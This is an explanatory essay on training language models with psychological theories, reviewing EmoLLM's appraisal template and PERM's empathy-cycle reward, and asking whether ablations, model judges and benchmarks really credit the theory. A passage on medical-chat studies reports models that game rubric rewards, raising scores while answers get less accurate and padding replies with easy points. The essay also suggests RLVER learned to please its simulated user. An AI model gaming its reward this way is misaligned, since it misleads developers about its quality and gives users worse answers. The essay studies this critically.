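# When theory from human psychology should structure how models are trained to behave

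## What it means to build a psychological theory into a model's training

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often borrow psychological theories of how people feel, judge or reason. They turn the parts of a theory into instructions, training examples or scores, hoping the model will behave better. The result is a theory-grounded system, meaning a model whose prompts, training data, rewards or architecture follow a named psychological theory.

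*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory of emotion to train a chatbot for people in distress. Before it replies, the model writes out the facts of the situation, the user's needs, the user's appraisals (how the user evaluates the event against their goals, needs and ability to cope) and the emotions that follow. It then chooses a strategy and answers. Dividing a task into named parts or steps is called decomposition, and here the steps come from the theory. This takes far more work than adding an instruction to be supportive.

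If the second chatbot turns out better, its developers cannot tell from the comparison whether the theory is a good guide to building chatbots or whether a model just does better when it makes notes first.

### Where a theory can enter

Training a chat model starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of books, articles and websites (*Large Language Model Psychometrics*, 2025). The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor conversation partner. It may respond to a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026).

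Post-training turns the base model into one that answers users. Developers usually start with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, which often follows, the model produces outputs, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A developer can introduce a psychological theory at five places. The easiest is the prompt, the text a model receives with a request. A prompt that lists the appraisal steps changes nothing inside the network, so the theory is gone once the list is removed. Training examples change the network itself. If a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of replies that follow the steps, the model will tend to produce the steps without being asked. The third place is the reward, where the developer gives more credit to outputs that fit the theory and doesn't need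 to show the model a good answer.

The training objective is the formula that training is meant to minimise. It can refer to quantities inside the network as well as to the output text. For example, a developer can use it to push two patterns of internal activity closer together because a theory holds that they overlap in people. Finally, a theory can shape the architecture, which is how the network itself is put together. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, split the layers of a pretrained model into four "expert" modules modelled on brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning, and a mix of memory and imagination. They first trained each expert on a small set of suitable examples, then trained a router that sends each token to an expert, and finally trained the whole model on a large general dataset.

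Developers often use several of these methods at once. Zhang and colleagues tried their appraisal steps as a prompt alone, and in the full system they put the steps into the training examples and the reward as well. Combining methods may be sensible engineering, but it makes it harder to tell which one affected the results.

### What developers borrow, and when

*A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) surveys 227 papers and sorts them by branch of psychology and stage of model development. Developmental psychology is used early, in choosing and ordering training data. Some researchers train on speech addressed to children; others give a model easy material before hard, citing Jean Piaget's account of how children build up knowledge in sequence. Behavioural psychology is most prominent in post-training, where reward and punishment have a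 counterpart in reinforcement learning. Social psychology, personality psychology and psycholinguistics (the study of how people process language) are used mostly in tests of finished models and in applications such as role-play. Cognitive psychology, with its theories of memory, attention and reasoning, appears at every stage.

Liu and colleagues attribute this unevenness mostly to some branches suiting some stages better than others, but they also report gaps. Reinforcement learning borrows terms from behavioural psychology but has made little use of partial reinforcement, which makes behaviour more persistent by rewarding it only some of the time, or of shaping, which rewards successive approximations to the desired behaviour. Work on personality relies on fixed traits and neglects theories of how traits develop. Developers have also made little use of research on group dynamics and identity,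 or of schema theory, which holds that people store knowledge as patterns formed through repeated experience.

The reviewers also criticize some of what developers do borrow. The Myers–Briggs personality types still appear in language-model papers despite long-standing criticism of their validity. The borrowed term "attention" means selective mental focus in psychology but a way of weighting tokens in a language model.

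A survey like this records where theories appear, but a theory's name in a paper is weak evidence that the theory influenced the system. Liu and colleagues themselves call the likeness between reinforcement learning from human feedback and Edward Thorndike's law of effect (behaviour with satisfying results tends to recur) a loose analogy. The algorithm would run the same way if nobody had mentioned Thorndike.

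### Three claims that come apart

Reports on theory-grounded systems tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the system showed an alignment gain, a measured improvement in how well the model's behaviour matches what its users or developers want. The second is that this particular theory caused the gain. The third and most ambitious is process correspondence, the claim that the network's internal computation has the parts the human theory describes, in the same order.

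A model's behaviour can improve even if the theory built into its training contributed nothing. Psychotherapy researchers call this problem "purple hat therapy", after a hypothetical treatment in which patients wear a purple hat while receiving an effective therapy, and the hat is credited with their improvement. The whole package passes its trial, but the trial doesn't test whether the hat helped. Rosen and Davison (2003), in *Psychology should list empirically supported principles of change (ESPs)*, therefore argued that professional bodies should identify the principles that make treatments work and stop recognising whole packages, many of them trademarked.

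A study of mazes clearly shows the language-model version of the hat. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through a 30-by-30 grid. One model saw only mazes and their correct routes. Another also saw, before each route, a written record of a standard search algorithm working through that maze. A third saw the records shuffled, so that each maze came with the record of an unrelated maze. On new mazes of the type used in training, the model trained on routes alone succeeded 10.0% of the time, the model trained on the correct records 79.9%, and the model trained on the shuffled records 83.3%.

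So the intermediate text helped enormously, but not because of its meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters instead, because accuracy fell when they shuffled only a small share of the records and recovered as that share grew. Solving mazes is very different from comforting someone, and a shuffled record still carries general information about what a search looks like. But anyone who had compared only the first two models would have attributed the 70-point gain to the algorithm's logic.

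A theory can also be useful in training without describing the network. If appraisal steps did beat every other set of steps, the reason might be that they put useful information, such as what the user needs, into the text, where the model can use it in the rest of the reply.

The maze models also show this gap. Even when trained on correct records, they often gave right answers with invalid records. In one test, only 51.8% of the correct routes on the longest mazes came with a valid record. Reinforcement learning widened the gap in one set of models, raising accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% while valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before its answer, is therefore poor evidence of how it computed that answer. Zhang and colleagues caution in *EmoLLM* that the model's appraisal traces are not guaranteed to explain how it decides.

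Building the theory into the architecture doesn't guarantee that each module performs the function it is named for, either. In a 2025 version of their work, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested their modules with a method that neuroscientists use to locate brain regions. The test for language picked out units in the language expert, but the test for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, did not pick out units in the social expert. The researchers attributed this to a small test set, and they may be right.

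### Comparisons that could credit the theory

A developer can show an alignment gain by comparing the model with the same model without the added structure. Attributing that gain to the theory takes more evidence. The usual method is an ablation, which removes one component of a system and measures what is lost, but this is not enough. The invented scores below, out of 100 for a supportive chatbot, illustrate the problem.

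| Version of the chatbot | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Theory's steps removed, nothing in their place | 60 |
| Theory's steps | 72 |
| Generic steps of the same number and length | 71 |
| Theory's steps, filled in from someone else's conversation | 68 |
| Steps that a model wrote for itself | 72 |

The ablation compares the top two rows and shows a loss of 12 points, but this overstates the contribution of appraisal theory, because the generic steps ("summarise, list what matters, plan, reply") recover 11 of those points. At most one point is left for the theory, and with a few hundred test conversations, one point could easily be noise. If the generic score were 62 instead of 71, the theory's share would be 10 points, but the ablation would still show a loss of 12, so it can't show how much of the loss is due to the theory.

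The generic version is a matched control, a comparison system with as much structure, text or computation as the theory-grounded one but without the theory. For example, *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (2026) tested a chatbot that tracks users' progress towards personal goals with markers taken from theory. Fifteen people used the full system, and another 15 used a version with the same conversation prompts and a similar closing summary but no markers. Any difference between the groups then has to come from the markers or from chance, and with groups of 15, chance is a plausible explanation.

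Comparisons also need to match texts for length, because a theory usually makes a model write more. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compared short patient descriptions built on a theory of the patient's thinking with descriptions a model wrote freely. When the researchers compared texts of equal length, the theory-based descriptions kept their large advantage in conveying patients' appraisals and coping strategies, but their advantage in conveying threat collapsed.

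The fourth row of the table, wrong content, tests whether the steps have to be about the case at hand. The maze study ran this test. The row for machine-written steps tests whether the steps had to come from a psychologist. A tie on that row is hard to interpret, because a model pretrained on a lot of psychology may write the theory's steps unprompted. In that case, the theory is useful but the developer didn't need to supply it.

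These comparisons all score outputs, so none of them directly tests process correspondence. Testing it requires taking measurements inside the network, changing the parts that supposedly carry out the process, and checking whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

### Outcomes and judges that do not assume the answer

Even a perfect set of controls fails if the score itself favours the theory. Education researchers have long faced the same problem. If one class studies Latin and another does not, a Latin test will show a large effect, but it won't show whether Latin is worth teaching. A test of English vocabulary would be fair to both classes. Slavin and Madden (2009) give this example in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, which examined studies that a US government-supported clearinghouse had accepted as sound. In mathematics, the average effect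 was 0.45 standard deviations on tests of material that only the experimental group had studied, and −0.03 on tests of material that both groups had studied. In reading, the figures were 0.51 and 0.06.

The gap is smaller in newer data, but it persists. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, analysed 54 effects from 32 randomised trials and found that effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on tests made by the trials' own researchers than on independent tests. However, they also note that an independent test may be too broad to detect a real but narrow benefit.

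For a chatbot, the counterpart of the vocabulary test is a theory-neutral outcome, a measure of success defined without the theory's terms. One example is whether users feel less distressed a day later. Whether the reply correctly identifies the user's appraisal is not theory-neutral, because appraisal is one of the theory's own terms.

Much current research instead uses a model judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Suppose the rubric awards points for recognising the user's needs, naming the appraisal and picking a strategy to suit the emotion. A model trained to follow those steps will score well, while one that comforts people in some other way will lose points. The test is circular because the rubric already assumes that following the theory makes a reply good, so a high score is not evidence for that assumption.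 If the same rubric was also used to calculate the reward during training, a high score shows mainly that training worked.

Two studies of medical chat show that training can raise such a score without improving the answers. Their rubrics list medical criteria rather than parts of a psychological theory, but the mechanism is the same. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models against rubrics and had strong judges compare them with the originals. The judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original when they didn't. Training made the answers more complete but, by the judges' scores, less accurate, relevant and concise.

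In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a small model's score on the kind of rubric it had trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes much of the damage to adding up points, which lets a model that misses the one urgent decision make up the lost marks with easy advice on things nobody asked about. A reward that gives separate marks for facts, needs, appraisals and emotions risks the same problem. But in creative and other writing tasks, judges without a rubric overwhelmingly preferred the trained model.

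A different bias arises when a model scores its own output, which *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) likens to a student grading their own exam. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this bias on criteria that a program can check. When an answer had failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if it was their own. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. Rewriting the rubric may not help much, since *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that the preference persisted in seven of eight judges with no rubric.

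Researchers can at least check for circularity. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) used a nine-part rubric to score empathy in conversations, then gave 50 of the conversations to four other models without the rubric and asked each for a single overall rating. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.748, so the rubric scores probably didn't just reflect one judge's taste. But the raters were all language models, which may share tastes that people lack. In the study of patient descriptions, the model judge rated the freely written texts slightly clearer, while human experts rated the theory-based ones much clearer.

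## A theory of emotion as a reasoning template for supportive dialogue

Appraisal theorists hold that a person's emotion depends on how they evaluate what happened, and that this is why people react differently to the same event. *The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) gives the example of overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about you at a party. Of more than 3,000 working adults in different countries, 43% said they would feel anger, 38% sadness, 24% contempt and 14% good humour, and many picked more than one.

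The psychologist Richard Lazarus, who helped found the theory in the 1960s, tested this idea by changing how people interpreted unpleasant films. *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions* (Lazarus, 1993) describes how he showed people footage of bloody workshop accidents and a painful initiation rite. Before the film, some viewers heard a recording that denied anyone was hurt or treated the footage as a safety lesson or anthropology. Others heard a recording that dwelt on the pain. Compared with viewers who saw the same films without either kind of recording, the first group reported less distress and had weaker heart-rate and skin responses, while the second group reacted more strongly.

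Theorists broadly agree on which evaluations, or appraisals, shape emotion. *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) lists a common core: whether the event bears on the person's goals, whether it helps or obstructs them, how certain it is, who or what caused it, and whether the person can cope. Different answers produce different emotions. Lazarus held that anger requires blame, the belief that someone who could have acted otherwise has demeaned you. After the same argument, one spouse may feel slighted and get angry while the other sees a threat to the marriage and becomes anxious. Pooled results from 309 studies support about three quarters of the links theorists had predicted between appraisals and emotions. The average correlation is 0.33, so any single appraisal is only a moderate guide to what someone feels.

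The theorists disagree about how the process runs. In Lazarus's version, the pattern of appraisals determines the emotion, which then shapes the bodily and behavioural response. In Klaus Scherer's version, a person makes four checks in a fixed order. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* lists these as relevance, implications, ability to cope, and fit with the person's norms and self-image. The result of each check can directly affect the body and behaviour, and naming the emotion is an optional later step. In both versions, appraisals can be fast and unconscious, and a person's response can change how they see the event.

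### From the theory to a template

EmoLLM, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, turns this theory into a set of headings that a model fills in before it replies. They call the scheme an Appraisal Reasoning Graph. Facts and needs lead to appraisals, appraisals lead to an emotion, and all of these lead to a response strategy. The "graph" is a fixed order for the model's written notes and adds no components to the network.

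Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a user who has a project due tomorrow. The user's manager has just asked for another revision tonight, and the user feels like shutting down and doesn't know where to start. The model's notes run as follows:

- **Facts:** the deadline is close, there is a new request, and the user can't get started.
- **Needs:** to regain some control, reduce the stress and make concrete progress.
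- **Appraisal:** the situation is urgent, the user feels unable to cope, and the manager may judge the result harshly.
- **Emotion:** overwhelm and anxiety, possibly helplessness.
- **Strategy:** steady the user first, then offer one small step.

The trained model's reply acknowledges the pressure and suggests opening the revision request to find the single most important change.

A simpler template would leave out the appraisal line. If the same user believed that the manager had held back the revision for a week out of spite, the deadline and workload would be the same, but the user would blame the manager and probably feel angry. Advice to begin with one small step would not address what was bothering them.

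However, the template simplifies the theory. It runs in one direction, it always names an emotion, and it puts into words a process that often happens without them. These features make it closer to Lazarus's version than to Scherer's. The last step also goes beyond the theory's main claims, which explain how a user's emotion arises, not what a helper should say. Lazarus's work on coping offers some guidance. He found that people mostly tackle a problem when they think they can change it, and otherwise mostly try to manage their feelings about it. But the rule for turning an appraisal into a good reply comes from EmoLLM's designers and the model that wrote its training examples.

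The template also can't help unless the model fills it in correctly. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) found that models linked emotions to whether an event served a person's goals but struggled with who was accountable for it.

### How EmoLLM learns to use it

Zhang and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters. They began the first training stage by continuing its pretraining on 1,300 emotional-support conversations, supplemented with entries from a database of common-sense knowledge about emotions. To finish the stage, they fine-tuned it on example answers that gpt-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote for a tenth of the training conversations. Some of these answers contained the full set of notes and others only a reply, so that EmoLLM could also learn when to skip the notes.

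The second stage is reinforcement learning in simulated conversations of up to eight turns, with gpt-5-mini playing the user from a short description of the situation. At each turn, EmoLLM produces four candidate replies. For each one, it then takes the user's perspective and predicts how the reply would change the user's needs, appraisals and emotions, which Zhang and colleagues call reverse-perspective reasoning. It can repeat this prediction to look up to three steps ahead.

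In their example, one candidate reply tells the overwhelmed user to make a checklist and finish one section at a time tonight. The user is predicted to feel even more pressured, because the advice assumes they feel able to organise the work, and they don't. The reply should therefore receive a lower reward than a gentler one.

A judge, again gpt-5-mini, scores each turn on several counts, which the training combines with fixed weights (a to e):

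turn score = a × factual reliability + b × quality of the notes + c × predicted effect on the user − d × overthinking

conversation score = sum of the turn scores + e × improvement in the user's emotional state

The overthinking penalty applies when the model writes notes for a simple question or looks further ahead than is useful. Training then compares each candidate with its group by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four candidates score 5, 6, 6 and 7, the last gets about +1.4 and the first about −1.4, so training makes replies like the last more likely and replies like the first less likely. The middle two get 0 and have no effect.

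Two of these rewards depend directly on appraisal theory. To score the notes, the judge checks whether the facts are grounded, the needs are justified, the appraisals are plausible and the emotion fits the appraisals. EmoLLM therefore earns reward for reasoning in the theory's terms, whether or not the user ends up better off.

For the predicted-effect reward, the judge checks whether the prediction fits the conversation, is psychologically plausible and is consistent with the chosen strategy, but not whether the simulated user then reacts that way. A reply that would make things worse should still score lower, because the bad outcome would conflict with a strategy of calming the user, but the reward is partly a test of whether the model's reasoning is consistent. The separate reward for emotional improvement measures the outcome more directly.

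Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much value the model can miss by looking only n steps ahead. The limit is γⁿR/(1 − γ), where each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before it and no step can be worth more than R. With γ at 0.9, this is 9R for one step and about 7.3R for three. The result is correct, but it applies to any reward of limited size, so it has nothing to do with emotion in particular, and it assumes that the model's predictions are right. In practice, looking three steps ahead worked better than looking one step ahead, but the gains shrank after that, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to prediction errors building up.

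### Results on four datasets

The tests used 100 scenarios from each of four sources: EmpatheticDialogues (conversations about emotional experiences), MSDialog (technical support), MedDialog (medical consultations) and peer-review comments from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A simulated user talked to each system, and a model judged after each turn whether the conversation had reached a satisfactory emotional resolution. The success rate is the share of conversations that reached one within the turn limit.

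EmoLLM succeeded in 92.1% of conversations on EmpatheticDialogues, 83.2% on MSDialog, 95.3% on MedDialog and 96.2% on the ICLR comments. It had a higher success rate than every other research system in the comparison, including PERM and RLVER, which put empathy or simulated emotion into the reward. It was also competitive with four small commercial models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on MSDialog (85.3%) and the ICLR comments (96.7%).

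The gain over the untrained Qwen model on EmpatheticDialogues was small because Qwen already succeeded 88.7% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.1 8B, success on the same dataset rose from 71.4% to 95.6%, which is good evidence that the whole package can help a weaker model. But they compared the trained Llama only with its own starting point, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the package caused the improvement.

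These results may not carry over to real conversations, because the simulated user seems easy to comfort. EmoLLM needed an average of 1.87 replies in successful conversations on EmpatheticDialogues and 1.21 in those on the ICLR comments. Few people in real distress would recover so quickly. EmoLLM was also trained with the same simulator, so it may have learned to satisfy gpt-5-mini playing a user rather than real people.

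The same model, gpt-5-mini, wrote EmoLLM's example answers and then judged its replies during reinforcement learning. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that a model acting as judge favours models trained on its own text or a related model's. The reward could therefore favour replies that resemble gpt-5-mini's as well as replies that give good support, and a related model used as the judge at test time would share that bias.

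The test measures are less circular than the training rewards. At test time, the judge rates the user's final emotional state, from distressed to relieved, and rates replies for warmth, validation and fit with the user's needs. It doesn't score the notes, so a system could do well without mentioning an appraisal.

People also preferred EmoLLM in a blinded internal check, which Zhang and colleagues treat as supplementary. They ranked full conversations from EmoLLM, the untrained model and a version fine-tuned on replies alone. Across 100 scenarios, EmoLLM's average rank was between 1.43 and 1.48 on each dataset, against 2.00 to 2.08 for the fine-tuned version and 2.44 to 2.57 for the untrained model. The preference for EmoLLM therefore isn't limited to model judges. But the fine-tuned version lacked both appraisals and reinforcement learning, so its lower rank can't be attributed to the missing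 appraisals.

### An ablation that falls below the starting point

To find out which parts mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the success rates on EmpatheticDialogues:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 88.7% |
| Full EmoLLM | 92.1% |
| Without the appraisal graph | 86.4% |
| Without the first training stage | 90.2% |
| Without the predicted-effect reward | 87.2% |

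The 5.7-point drop from removing the graph does not measure the graph's contribution, because the whole system gains only 3.4 points over the untrained model. The three losses in the table add up to 12.5 points, almost four times that gain.

The version without the graph does worse than a model with no extra training, so it is a poor stand-in for EmoLLM without appraisal theory. The rest of the system is built around the graph. The example answers follow its headings, one reward scores the notes, and another scores predictions about needs, appraisals and emotions. Removing the graph may leave a training process whose parts no longer fit together. If so, part of the 5.7 points reflects that mismatch rather than the loss of appraisal theory.

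Chance could also account for some of the difference. With 100 scenarios and three evaluation runs, the standard error of a difference between two success rates near 90% is roughly 2.5 points, even if the runs are fully independent. The 2.3-point gap between the version without the graph and the untrained model is smaller than that. Zhang and colleagues also trained each model only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with repeated training.

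The judge's ratings give better evidence that the graph has an effect. Without it, ratings of the user's final emotional state fell by 0.26 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale across the four datasets, and ratings of the replies' empathy fell by 0.27 to 0.42. Removing the graph lowered both ratings more than removing either of the other two parts did, except on MSDialog, where removing the predicted-effect reward lowered the emotional-state rating slightly more. A pattern this regular is unlikely to be due to chance, but any set of notes that organised the model's reasoning might have produced it.

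### The graph as a prompt

Zhang and colleagues also prompted the untrained model with the graph, which tests the template without the training built around it. The most useful comparison is with ICL-AIF, which also leaves the network unchanged. *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023) introduced this method for models bargaining over a price, with an AI critic giving them written advice for the next round. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, models role-play an emotional conversation and another model gives feedback on it. ICL-AIF is not built on appraisal theory, but its success rate was slightly higher than the graph prompt's on all four datasets.

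This counts against the idea that appraisal theory is especially effective as a set of instructions. If working through needs and appraisals were much better than other ways of thinking about a reply, the advantage should have shown up here. However, the comparison isn't matched, because ICL-AIF uses an extra model and further rounds of text, and that additional computation may have made up for a weaker structure. The critic may also discuss needs and feelings unprompted.

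The result also leaves open whether the graph is useful in training. A template that adds little as a prompt could still produce consistent examples for a model to learn from, or give the judge something definite to score.

The length of EmoLLM's outputs suggests that much of the benefit may come through training. On average, EmoLLM writes only 20 to 23 more tokens per turn than the untrained model. Five headings with a useful note under each would take more than that, so unless its replies became much shorter, the trained model must often skip the notes or keep them very brief. It also stops writing predictions about the user after training.

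### Factual accuracy

A chatbot can be supportive and still give wrong medical advice, so Zhang and colleagues also had a model judge check facts. The table gives the percentage of responses the judge considered correct.

| Version | EmpatheticDialogues | MSDialog | MedDialog | ICLR comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 73.4 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| First training stage only | 72.3 | 87.5 | 76.1 | 78.9 |
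| Full EmoLLM | 80.3 | 95.4 | 91.9 | 86.7 |

The first stage alone made the model less accurate everywhere, with the largest drop, 11.4 points, in medical conversations. A developer who stopped after this stage could end up with a chatbot that sounds more caring but gives worse information. The stage combines continued pretraining on emotional material with fine-tuning on appraisal notes, so we can't tell from the figures which caused the drop.

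Reinforcement learning more than reversed the damage. But that stage directly rewards factual reliability, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge accounts for part of the improvement. They also suggest that the graph helps by making the model write down the facts first. That is plausible, but their ablation measures success, turns, emotional state and empathy, not accuracy, so an accuracy reward without the theory might have worked just as well.

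### The missing comparison and the missing users

An experiment could test whether appraisal theory itself contributes to the results by keeping both training stages, the simulated user and all the rewards, but replacing the graph with equally long notes under ordinary headings such as "situation", "priorities", "options" and "plan". The judge would score those notes for coherence, and the model would predict the user's next message without mentioning appraisals. Zhang and colleagues do not include a matched control of this kind in their comparisons.

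The other gap is the lack of testing with real users. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measures rely on model judges, which may be biased, and that simulated conversations may not capture the range of real emotional interactions. They call for tests in more varied real-world settings. They also caution that EmoLLM does not replace professional support, and that systems that model people's emotions can lead users to trust them too much or can influence users in unintended ways. Short conversations with a simulated user cannot measure either of these last two risks.

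## A theory of empathy as a reward

EmoLLM used a theory of emotion mainly to shape what a model writes before it replies. Other projects have based a reward on a theory of what makes a good listener.

The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard proposed this theory in *The empathy cycle* (1981), building on Carl Rogers's work on therapy. A listener takes in what another person is expressing and vividly senses what it is like for them (resonation). The listener then shows this understanding, in words or otherwise (expression). Finally, the other person becomes aware of being understood (reception). They usually say more, and the process starts again.

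Suppose a woman tells a friend that she didn't get a promotion. The friend may realise that the woman is hurt because she trained the man who got it, and may say so, and the woman may feel understood. But the friend might realise it and keep quiet, or say it when the woman is too upset to listen. Barrett-Lennard called this loss between phases slippage, and he expected measures taken at different phases to be moderately related at best.

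*The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) cites evidence that outside judges' ratings of a therapist's empathy usually correlate only weakly with how well clients feel understood, and sometimes not at all. Barrett-Lennard thought that feeling understood should have the most direct link to whether the client benefits. He also held that repeating someone's words back in a concerned manner, with no inner response, is not empathy.

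### Three scores and a penalty

If one phase of empathy can succeed while another fails, a reward that measures only one phase may miss failures in the others. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each phase separately. The model reads a short description of a user, the user's situation and a message. It writes an analysis of what the user is feeling, followed by a reply. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scores the result from 1 to 5 on each of three rubrics.

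Under the resonation rubric, the analysis earns 2 points for naming the right emotion and 5 for explaining why the event matters to this person's identity, values or needs. Under the expression rubric, the reply's tone earns low marks for customer-service phrases and high marks for fresh wording that suits the user. Under the reception rubric, the judge imagines being the user and scores how the reply would make them feel.

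These scores don't closely match what Barrett-Lennard described. Resonation was something the listener experiences, whereas PERM rewards text about the user, which a network could produce without any internal counterpart to resonation. No user receives the reply, and each training exchange ends after one message and one reply, so the cycle never repeats.

PERM combines the three scores, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a harmonic mean:

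empathy reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

Suppose rescaling means dividing by five. Marks of 4, 4 and 3 become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the reward is 3/(1.25 + 1.25 + 1.67) = 0.72. Marks of 5, 5 and 1 become 1, 1 and 0.2, and the reward is 3/(1 + 1 + 5) = 0.43. An ordinary average would be 0.73 in both cases. With the harmonic mean, a model can't make up for misreading the user by writing well. This fits the idea of a process that can fail at any step, but Barrett-Lennard proposed no such formula, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues don't compare it with an ordinary average.

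They also added a fourth score that isn't part of the Empathy Cycle. A "bystander" judge marks the reply out of 100, with 20 marks each for useful content, clarity, efficiency, neutrality and accuracy, and gives no credit for emotional expressiveness. The reward falls by half of any shortfall, measured as a fraction of 100. If the reply that earned 0.72 gets 70 from the bystander, it loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, leaving 0.57. This penalty is meant to stop the model from putting on a show of empathy at the expense of a useful conversation.

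### Scores on EQ-Bench3

Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 3,000 examples based on EmpatheticDialogues. They tested it on EQ-Bench3, a benchmark that uses a model to score responses to difficult social situations out of 100.

| Version | EQ-Bench3 score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60.1 |
| RLVER | 61.8 |
| Trained with a general-purpose reward model | 62.3 |
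| Trained with PERM | 66.6 |

PERM also improved two other models, raising Llama 3.1 8B from 53.8 to 63.3 and the much stronger Qwen3-4B from 83.1 to 85.7.

The general-purpose reward model is the closest comparison here to a matched control. It scores the overall quality of a response and doesn't use the Empathy Cycle. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used it to train the same model on the same amount of data, so PERM's 4.3-point lead over it is more informative than PERM's lead over the untrained model. But PERM's judge follows detailed instructions about emotional support, and the general-purpose model doesn't. Equally detailed instructions that weren't based on Barrett-Lennard's theory might have worked just as well, and the paper doesn't test this.

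*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the one-sided alternative, because its reward comes only from the user's reaction. A language model plays users, each with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user reasons through how the reply made them feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message. The reward is the final emotion score divided by 100.

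RLVER training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark that uses the same kind of simulated user as the training. On EQ-Bench3, the trained model beat the untrained one by only 1.7 points, which suggests that much of what it learned was how to score well with the simulated user.

But RLVER's low score doesn't show that a one-sided reward is worse than a two-sided one, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues used RLVER as released, without retraining it on their own data. RLVER had been trained on longer conversations, which were in Chinese.

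### Do both sides of the exchange matter?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a reward should cover both the supporter and the person seeking support. Their ablation is the best available test of that argument.

| Score removed from the reward | EQ-Bench3 score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | |
| Resonation | 62.3 | 4.3 |
| Expression | 66.2 | 0.4 |
| Reception | 65.6 | 1.0 |
| Bystander | 64.9 | 1.7 |

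Reception is the only score taken from the user's side. A model trained without it still gains 5.5 of the 6.5 points, so the user's side seems to add little. The bystander, which isn't part of the theory, contributed more than either expression or reception. The ablation doesn't include a version trained on reception alone, which would test how much the user's side adds by itself.

The smaller losses may be due to chance. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model repeatedly in RLVER's environment and found that chance differences between runs moved its EQ-Bench 3 score by about four points either way. Their judge differed from PERM's, and PERM's results look steadier. Changing the bystander's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 or 1.0 moved PERM's score by no more than 0.4. Even so, only the loss from removing resonation clearly stands out from chance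 variation.

Expression and reception might still matter together. Both rubrics penalize stock phrases and reward replies that suit the user's emotional state, so when one is missing, the other may compensate. An ablation that removes one score at a time can't detect this overlap. Removing expression alone lowered the benchmark's warmth score from 12.7 to 12.1 out of 20, and removing reception alone lowered it to 11.7.

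The resonation result is the best evidence that part of the theory helped. But resonation is also the only score given to the analysis, so without it nothing directly rewards the model for thinking carefully before it replies.

RLVER's results suggest that thinking before replying helps even without a theory of empathy. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained some versions of their model to plan a reply strategy before answering, without giving them phases of empathy to work through. On the researchers' own benchmark, these versions scored 79.2 with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and 72.0 with another, compared with 61.7 and 68.3 for versions not trained to plan. PERM's resonation rubric may be a good way to reward planning, but a plain rubric for accurate and specific analysis may work equally well.

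### A familiar test and an unexpected tie

PERM does well on EQ-Bench3 because the benchmark measures much of what PERM was rewarding. The resonation rubric rewards finding hidden feelings and needs, which overlaps with the benchmark's score for insight into the user's "latent concerns". The expression rubric rewards warmth and sounding human, and the benchmark scores both by name. This is a mild form of the circular evaluation described earlier. The benchmark's judge may also have its own biases, since fine-tuning on human-written replies cut the score to 38.2, though Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the uneven quality of those replies.

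Sixty-eight people also compared pairs of replies. On situations from EQ-Bench3, they preferred PERM to the model trained with the general-purpose reward 66.7% of the time for empathy and 72.2% for dealing with the situation. This is good evidence that the benchmark gain isn't just an artifact of using a model as the judge.

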